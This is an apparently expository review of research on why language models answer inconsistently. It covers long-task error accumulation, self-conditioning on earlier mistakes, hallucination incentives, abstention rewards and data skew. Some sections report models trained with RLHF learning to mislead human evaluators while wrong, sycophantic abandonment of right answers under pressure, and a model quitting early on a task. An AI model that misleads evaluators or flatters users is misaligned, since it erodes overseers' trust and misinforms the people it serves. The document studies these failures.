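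The format of the answer may explain much of this difference. Apple prompted the model to list each move as a disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. This list doesn't record where the other disks are, so after 40 moves the model has to work out the position from everything it has written. GPT-4.1 mini wrote down the new position after every move, so it didn't have to do this.

For River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings but almost no thought. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeatedly, so no actor is ever without their own agent. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of moves solve them. Gemini also had little difficulty with the small puzzles for a two-person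 boat, including the 11-move problem that the models Apple tested had failed to solve. That failure was therefore specific to particular models from early 2025 and is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

Newer models can also carry out much longer procedures in one reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked for the sum of the numbers for a long series of words. They looked for the longest series on which a model was right at least 80% of the time. If errors are equally likely at each step, that length $K$ implies an error rate per step of $1-0.8^{1/K}$:

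| Model | Longest series | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Adding numbers is easier than moving disks, since a model can add in any order and in batches. Still, GPT-5 is more than a year old, and 2,176 steps is over eight times as long as the eight-disk solution.

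Apple's evidence that the collapse happened well inside the token limit has held up. However, the team was wrong to suspect a fundamental barrier, because a small model got far with a strategy and one move per call. Lawsen correctly identified the unsolvable puzzles and the token limit at 13 disks, but neither explains a wrong move 400 tokens into an answer.

### Long inputs that fit in the window

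An experiment that tests whether length alone harms a model has to keep the task and the relevant information fixed while adding text, because in ordinary use extra text also brings extra information. For example, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, varied the number of frames that models received from each video between 10 and 500. Accuracy across 234 tasks rose steadily with more frames, which made the input much longer but also showed the models more of what happened.

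Sinha and colleagues came closer to testing length alone. They gave the model one word per turn. It had to look up the word's number in a list that stayed in the context, add it to a running total, and reply with the total without a chain of thought. The model did not need to plan or use outside knowledge. The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion weights.

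All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would complete 15 turns without a mistake 86% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with correct ones to isolate the effect of conversation length. The smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Part of that gap probably comes from harder arithmetic rather than length, because the total starts at zero, so the first turn takes no arithmetic, and is typically in the hundreds by turn 100. Larger models did better on this test, and three with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100.

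A hundred turns of one word and one number are far shorter than a 27,000-token contract. The experiment shows that length does little harm to a large model in a short, tidy conversation, which does not contradict Anthropic's warning that recall gets worse in long contexts. An annex on the last page of a long document, worded much like several other passages, is harder to find than a word in a list.

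### Errors already in the context

Sinha and colleagues also filled the history with wrong totals. The more of the earlier replies were wrong, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier mistakes. The length of the conversation and the size of the sums cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because the comparison is between different histories at the same turn. Large models that were almost perfect after a correct history also got worse after a faulty one, so they could still do the sum but did it less reliably.

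Pretraining offers a plausible explanation, since the likeliest continuation of a long record of wrong totals is another wrong total.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each reply, the effect disappeared, even after a history in which every total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that the models may have started fresh on each turn because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Removing earlier turns also helped the non-reasoning models, which supports the second explanation. Telling those models to check their answers helped only partly.

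Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that reasoning doesn't always give this protection. They gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The problems were ones that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. In most of the open models, accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. These are averages over the four sets of competition mathematics:

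| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

GPT-5 lost only about three points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also seem to have lost little, but six of the twelve scores printed for one are identical to the other's, which looks like a copying error.

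Even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, most models still did much worse than with no draft at all, so failing to notice the error was not the only cause. Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, because a program can compare the structures of the solutions. Answers written after a wrong draft resembled that draft more closely than answers written without one, so the models were reusing parts of an approach they had been told to reject. Results varied when a model had itself recognised the draft as wrong. The Nemotron models recovered at least part of the lost accuracy and sometimes did better than without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its usual level.

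Both papers tested Qwen3 reasoning models, so the choice of model can't explain why their results differ, but the tasks probably can. In the running-total task, the wrong replies belong to earlier turns, and the model can do the next sum without referring to them. In the other task, the wrong draft is an attempt at the problem the model has to solve, and the prompt requires the model to read it closely.

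This may help explain why models so often fail to improve an answer when asked to review it, since the first answer is then in the context. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own solution, its accuracy fell from round to round. Accuracy rose steadily when they instead took the majority answer from the model's independent attempts. So if the manager doubts a reply about clause 14, asking again in a new conversation will probably work better than asking in the same one, at least with a smaller model.

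### Room to reason

A model that isn't allowed to write out its reasoning can perform very few steps in sequence. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add four numbers from the word list in one turn, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could add more than 100. Switching reasoning off or setting a very low output limit can therefore make a capable model fail at simple multi-step questions.

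A higher token limit doesn't help if the model leaves the extra tokens unused, as Apple's experiment showed when reasoning got shorter on the largest puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini also used fewer tokens per request once puzzles exceeded the sizes it could solve. They interpret this as the model giving up on a task it has implicitly judged too hard. In both experiments, lower token use coincided with wrong answers, but that doesn't establish that using more tokens would have produced correct ones.

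Current models sometimes stop early too. According to Head Topics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動*, a Japanese news summary, a group named Goodhart Labs asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do hard calculations without a calculator. In one version of the test, the tool for entering answers could also serve as a calculator. The model almost never cheated by using it, but it quit within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs, compared with 6 of 19 when no calculator was available. It also got more answers right when no calculator was available, because it worked longer. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 23. If the effect is real, something about the situation changed the model's effort while its token limits stayed the same. Training for shorter reasoning is one possible cause of this early stopping.

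Kelly and colleagues found on Humanity's First Exam that extra reasoning also helps much more with text and symbols than with pictures. If a model has miscounted the mugs in a picture, a longer chain of thought still starts from the wrong count. But a model can write symbols out and go through them one at a time.

More reasoning can even appear to lower accuracy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores at four levels of effort on questions about how mechanisms work and on retrodiction, which is inferring what happened earlier from what is visible now.

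| Effort | Retrodiction | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 48% | 58% |
| High | 64% | 64% |
| Extra high | 50% | 61% |
| Maximum | 56% | 61% |

The paper highlights the 14-point drop in retrodiction from high to extra high effort, and concludes that deliberate reasoning is not the main source of success on such questions. The drop is weak evidence for that conclusion. All nine retrodiction scores in the paper, including those of two other models, are even numbers, which suggests that there were 50 questions. Fourteen points would then be seven questions, and two runs with the same settings could easily differ by that much. The 16-point gain from medium to high effort is uncertain for the same reason. Claude Opus 5.5 gained ten points from medium to high and then lost two, so the safer reading is that the benefit of more effort levels off.

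Reasoning was more clearly wasted on Apple's easy puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution early in its chain of thought and then explored wrong ones, so solutions late in the chain were less accurate than early ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and found the right one later. In another experiment, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns at Towers of Hanoi. The pair kept using tokens on puzzles they couldn't solve and began to struggle at only four disks. They rarely broke the rules, but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

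### Whether errors simply add up

One simple theory needs no special effect of length at all. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and any error is fatal, then the chance of completing $T$ steps is

$$p^T$$

Lawsen cites the argument as one that others have used to show that language models must fail on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the longest task on which the chance of success is still $s$:

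$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, one with 99.9% about 693, and one with 99.99% about 6,900. Improvements too small to notice on a short test can therefore make a model just as reliable on tasks ten times as long.

The formula also shows how a constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse when accuracy is graphed against the number of disks. Each extra disk in Towers of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves one size 90% of the time would solve the next five sizes 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% of the time.

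Apple's data don't fit a steady error rate per move, however. If the first error typically comes at about move 40, a model with the same accuracy on every move would solve the 31-move puzzle only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, so its accuracy per move must have been lower on bigger puzzles, starting quite early in the solution. It also got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzles made each move harder, perhaps the number of disks the model had to track.

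Researchers have tested the theory on agents doing realistic work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often agents succeed at tasks that take people from minutes to many hours. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant failure rate for each minute of human working time fits these results well. In Forethought's article of the same title, the reasoning is that a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

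Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival, which lets the failure rate change over time. With $h$ for the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If it is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates point to a falling rate, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong. A web page that builds on the analysis, *The Half-Life Tax*, gives values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. If $h$ is one hour in every case, those values imply:

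| Task length | Constant rate ($\kappa=1$) | $\kappa=0.9$ | $\kappa=0.6$ | People ($\kappa=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 9% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 1% | 9% | 22% |

Agents do better than the simple theory predicts on long tasks but worse on short ones, where people might hope for near-perfect reliability. Under a constant rate, this agent would be 99% reliable on tasks that take a person about 52 seconds. With $\kappa$ at 0.6, it would be that reliable only on tasks that take a person three seconds. Both figures are extrapolated well beyond the range where the curves were fitted, but the difference between them shows how much the choice of curve matters.

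Averaging over varied tasks can produce a falling failure rate even if the agent doesn't become more careful as it works, because the curve comes from comparing success on tasks of different lengths. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each group. Overall, it completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict 4% for four-hour tasks. Nearly all the successes on the four-hour tasks come from the group with the longer half-life.

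Self-conditioning should make agents worse as their mistakes accumulate, but a falling failure rate is consistent with it if any error is fatal. In that case, a run that is still going has no errors in its context for the model to imitate. Self-conditioning can affect the outcome only where an agent survives its early mistakes, for example when it writes a faulty function and carries on building. METR's results don't include enough detail about individual runs to show how often that happens.

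*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by a writer who has worked with METR, warns against simple versions of both theories and adds three explanations. Long tasks tend to have vaguer goals and require more judgment. They may also need specialised knowledge, though the writer doubts that this explains METR's results. Finally, they require an agent to manage its time, and models are poor at estimating how long their work takes and often persist with failing approaches.

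## Training objectives and their trade-offs

Developers train language models on several objectives, and each could make their reasoning inconsistent in a different way. Pretraining favours likely text, right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, preference training rewards whatever raters like, and pressure for short answers that use little compute can remove steps from the reasoning. Training can also make the wrong reading of a contract clause likely, so a chatbot may favour that reading even with the whole contract in its context window and plenty of room to reason.

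### Predicting the next token

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained only on true text can still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

The proof compares writing valid text with an easier task, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. Half the items in the judging test come from the training text, which by assumption contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if it accepts every text to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Suppose it wrongly accepts some error. That error makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but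 the model writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the mistake counts at least twice as much in writing as in judging. A similar argument covers valid texts that the model wrongly rejects. The result is

$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{error rate in judging}) - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. For an obscure person's birthday, $\mathcal{E}$ contains 364 wrong dates and $\mathcal{V}$ contains the right date and "I don't know". If nothing in the training text indicates the right date, judging whether a date is correct is close to guesswork and the bound on errors is high.

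A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer will also be inconsistent. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. If a model is equally likely to give any of 365 dates, three answers will all differ 99% of the time.

The theorem applies only to pretrained models before post-training. The paper notes that a program would never hallucinate if it answered what it could with a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could in principle teach a model to do much the same, so something else must explain why these errors persist.

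### Why a guess never loses

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Answering is worth $p-(1-p)L$ on average, which is above zero only if

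$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, the examiner solves $t = L/(1+L)$ and gets a penalty of $L = t/(1-t)$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25$, or 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) The table gives the expected score from answering, where abstaining always scores zero:

| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
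|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, the chatbot that is 70% sure about clause 14 should say that it doesn't know.

Most benchmarks score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" may still have scored lower than a "fair" answer containing a hallucination.

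Right-or-wrong grading does not reward erratic guessing, however. If the chance that yes is correct is 0.7, a chatbot that always says yes scores 0.7 points on average, while one that says yes 70% of the time and no otherwise averages only $0.7^2+0.3^2$, or 0.58. A model trained to the limit on this objective would give its best guess every time. The incentive to guess contributes to inconsistency indirectly, by replacing "I don't know", which would be the same reply on every attempt, with a pick from several candidates. When the candidates are about equally likely, as with an unknown birthday, the grading favours none of them.

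In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found that changing the prompt often changes a model's answers while its overall accuracy stays about the same. They concluded that many hallucinations are random guesses rather than fixed misconceptions.

An experiment in the *Nature* paper allows a rough estimate of how many. Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 obscure factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. In one condition, the model answered each question once. In another, it answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The paper gives scores with no penalty and with a penalty of one point, and the difference between them is the share of wrong answers:

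| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with agreement check | Wrong, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, so most of their errors on these questions changed from one attempt to the next. It removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers, probably because that model had already declined to answer about a third of the questions and so had made fewer guesses. Most of the remaining errors were ones the model made twice.

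The check also removed some right answers, so every model scores lower on plain accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this discourages developers from adopting such methods, because accuracy is the main figure on most leaderboards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations plausibly influence which models and methods developers keep, but that influence can't be overwhelming, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, while o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time.

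### Telling a model what an error costs

Stating a penalty for errors in the prompt reduces guessing but doesn't stop it, so models probably don't guess only because they assume that errors carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues tested this with the same four models, which abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and the change improved their scores. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them.

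Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found an even weaker response to stated penalties. They told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, on grade-school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. With a penalty of 25, a model that always answers and is right 90% of the time averages $0.9 - 0.1\times 25$, or −1.6 points per question.

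The two results probably differ partly because the questions do. A model has a fairly clear sign that it is guessing when an obscure date was not in its training data, but a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can look just like a correct one. Either way, models act far more confidently than their accuracy justifies, and an instruction in the prompt does not fix that.

### Changing the reward

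Experiments that change the reward and keep the rest of the training the same provide better evidence that the objective matters. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward was one point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

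$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big]$$

The bracket is smallest when $q = p$, and the reward is then $p^2$. So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence, but only 0.40 if it states 100%.

Some penalties of this kind don't work. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn about $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. An answer certain to be wrong, stated at 0% confidence, would earn zero, so the model would learn to give wrong answers deliberately.

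Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs in two thirds of the examples. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
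|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for accuracy and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Ordinary reinforcement learning also reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose towards the model's inflated confidence. The model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their figures support this only for the other tests.

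Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the new reward had an error of 0.09 without that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The experiment also tested whether the model's confidence levels were consistent with each other. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence in all its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. A chatbot breaks this rule if it answers yes with 90% confidence in one conversation and no with 90% confidence in another. After training on the new reward, the totals on HotpotQA were close to 100%. On unfamiliar tests they were often still too high, though closer to 100% than after ordinary training. The new reward made the model less confident in its contradictory answers, but did not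 necessarily make them rarer.

Mohamadi and colleagues penalized errors during training. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored $-\lambda$. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and varied $\lambda$ while keeping almost everything else fixed. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and hardly ever abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The model then abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it could solve. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

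They repeated the experiment with a larger model on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by only one point. A penalty of 10 removed more errors but lost about three right answers for every wrong answer it prevented. The higher penalty is a good choice where an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but a poor one for homework.

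A model trained on the puzzles with a penalty of 1 also sometimes abstained from a puzzle on one attempt and answered it on another. When it abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again, and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Rewarding abstention over wrong answers can also teach a model to abstain too often. Many training methods have the model answer each question several times and reinforce the replies that score above the group's average. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can go wrong early in training, when the model rarely finds the right answer. Most groups that mix abstentions with answers then contain no correct answers, so abstaining scores highest. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and the model stops learning. In the puzzle experiment, the model trained with a penalty of 10 came close to this, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles at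 one point before it recovered.

One remedy, described in *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses inconsistency to adjust the reward for abstaining. The model attempts each question repeatedly, and its attempts indicate how confident it is. The method kept the original accuracy and had the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but it beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found, across several models, that changing the reward for abstaining shifts the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

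### Rewarding what raters like

Preference training rewards replies that people rank highly. When raters can tell which reply is right, the replies they prefer are mostly correct. But if the right answer depends on a document's annex and raters never open it, training can reinforce a confident yes that the annex contradicts.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known demonstration that models trained on an imperfect reward can learn to persuade human evaluators even when they are wrong, though its models are now old. For comparison, the researchers rewarded a model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, so its explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators of the question-answering task tended to say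 they were unsure.

Persuasive errors make a model's inconsistency harder to resolve, even if they don't themselves make it less consistent. A manager who gets a yes from the model in one conversation and a no in another will look for the weaker argument, but preference training may have made both look strong.

Training for tone alone can reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warm became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. This happened even though the instructions for making replies warmer included preserving every factual detail. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critical essay on the language people use about AI, puts the rise in error rates from such training at 10–30%.

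Sycophancy makes answers depend on who is asking. A customer who wants to leave a contract and a supplier who wants to keep the customer may get opposite readings of the same clause. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four tasks and concluded that it probably reflects how such models are trained.

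### Giving up right answers under pressure

A sycophantic chatbot should also back down when a user objects. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) measured this by challenging four systems' answers to 237 exam questions over three rounds. The number right at the start follows from the other figures, if the changes compare each system's first and last answers:

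| System | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers repaired | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 205 | 43 | 10 | 172 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 192 | 38 | 17 | 171 |
| GPT-4o | 166 | 41 | 18 | 143 |
| Sider Fusion | 142 | 27 | 25 | 140 |

The most accurate system lost the most right answers, partly because it started with the most. Some answers also seem to have changed from right to wrong and back. After the first challenge, Gemini kept only 149 of its 205 right answers, a loss of 56. By the end its net loss was only 43, so at least 13 right answers had returned.

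Researchers at the University of Arizona saw similar swings when they tested seven models, as University of Arizona News reported in September 2026 under the headline *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. They repeated false statements over long conversations and argued with the models with increasing force. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, a pattern the team calls reverberation. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as easiest to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

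Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. That result leaves out any right answers that a second chance would have made wrong. All seven models are at least a generation old. The senior author, Marvin Slepian, said the same flaws had persisted through three years of work. That fairly describes the models in the study but is not evidence about those of late 2026.

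Neither experiment compared models trained on different objectives, and a model could change its answer under pressure for other reasons. People often concede when someone contradicts them, so a model trained only to predict text might learn to do the same. False statements that stay in the context can also make later answers more likely to be consistent with them, as earlier mistakes did in the running-total experiment. A model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will sometimes switch even when nobody has objected, so a fair test needs a control in which the user just repeats the question.

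Changing an answer after a user objects can be reasonable. Suppose the chatbot answers yes, giving it a probability of 0.7, and users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones. After an objection, the odds on yes fall from 7:3 to 7:9, a probability of about 44%, so the chatbot should switch to no. In the nursing test, the challenges followed a script and so gave no evidence about whether an answer was right, but the models had no way to detect this.

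All seven models in the Arizona study were easier to mislead on obscure topics. The team infers that more training data on a topic makes a model harder to mislead, which suggests that data matters as much as the objective. A researcher who tested whether chatbots stick to the facts about films and novels wrote in The Laconia Daily Sun in 2026 that Claude resisted falsehoods best, with Gemini and DeepSeek well behind. The researcher added that the reason for the difference isn't clear. The warmth experiment indicates that post-training can probably increase sycophancy, but it has not been shown that preference training is the main cause in commercial chatbots.

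### Pressure for short answers

Long chains of thought cost money, so some developers subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, and that checking the annexes takes 1,000 tokens and changes the answer from wrong to right in one contract out of 50. The check then adds 0.02 points on average, and if the penalty for 1,000 tokens is larger than that, training will favour skipping it. The model would lose little average accuracy, but it would be wrong about every contract in which the annex matters. It might also skip the check on some attempts and not others, which would make its answers inconsistent.

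*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested shorter reasoning imposed at the time of use, although it is sometimes taken as evidence about training for shorter reasoning. The experiments used reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. One method of shortening their reasoning inserted a sentence stating that the thinking was already finished, and the other told the model to stay within a token budget.

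They measured three kinds of inconsistency:

- different answers to the same question in different settings, such as multiple choice and open-ended
- answers that changed because of a misleading hint, such as a remark that most students had chosen A
- reasoning that did not match the explanation given to the user

For the settings and the hints, the disagreement that already existed between repeated runs was subtracted so that ordinary sampling would not count as inconsistency. Both methods increased all three kinds of inconsistency. In the tests with hints, skipping the reasoning nearly doubled the inconsistency. Under a budget, reasoning fell from 78% to 33% of Qwen3-8B's response, and the model more often left out the hint that had influenced it.

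Some of the inconsistency in the budget results may come from truncation. The researchers set each budget at the model's own average length for the task and enforced it as a hard output limit, so any response that would have run longer than average had to be compressed or cut off. A model trained to be brief could behave better, because it might have learned which steps it can safely leave out. The small models trained to verify their solutions needed fewer tokens, which suggests that this is possible.

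### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model to give correct answers, however well or badly they are written. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, this reward alone raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% on HotpotQA and from 56.1% to 72.9% on mathematics. *KARL* found that gains from right-or-wrong rewards carried over to unfamiliar tasks, although the model stopped abstaining.

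Reasoning training can make answers more consistent too. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its chain of thought, reliably gives the correct answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data. If so, neither the data nor the way the models process text can explain the difference.

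The claim about fluency is also somewhat unfair to preference training. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this training makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which raters can often recognise as false.

These gains depend on someone being able to check the answer. To reward correct readings of clause 14, a developer would need lawyers to check the annex, and their time costs far more than a test script. The gains also don't always carry over to other tasks. The right-or-wrong reward that added 23 points on HotpotQA added less than one point on the six other tests.

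## Skewed training data

A model trained on the right objective can still learn the wrong thing from its examples. People use "data bias" for several problems with those examples, and each should make a model inconsistent in a different way.

| Problem in the data | In the contract example | Inconsistency to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks and answers are much more frequent than others | Clauses like this one nearly always permit termination | The same wrong answer every time on unusual contracts |
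| The text contains contradictions and people's reasoning errors | Lawyers disagree about such clauses, or share a mistake | Split answers where writers disagree, and people's mistakes where they err alike |
| Test questions leaked into training | A textbook printed this contract with its answer | Right answers to the original wording, fewer to a reworded copy |
| Few texts show someone finding and correcting a mistake | Published opinions leave out abandoned drafts | The model corrects a user's mistake but not the same mistake in its own reply |

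### Why a fixed skew gives the same answer each time

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how a skew in the data combines with the text of a particular contract:

$$\text{odds of yes} = \text{odds in similar training examples} \times \text{weight of this contract's text}$$

A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text should behave roughly like this. Suppose that yes outnumbers no by nine to one in similar training examples. The model's probability of yes then depends on how much weight it gives to the annex:

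| Weight of the annex | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 4 to 1 for no | 69% |
| 9 to 1 for no | 50% |
| 20 to 1 for no | 31% |
| 100 to 1 for no | 8% |

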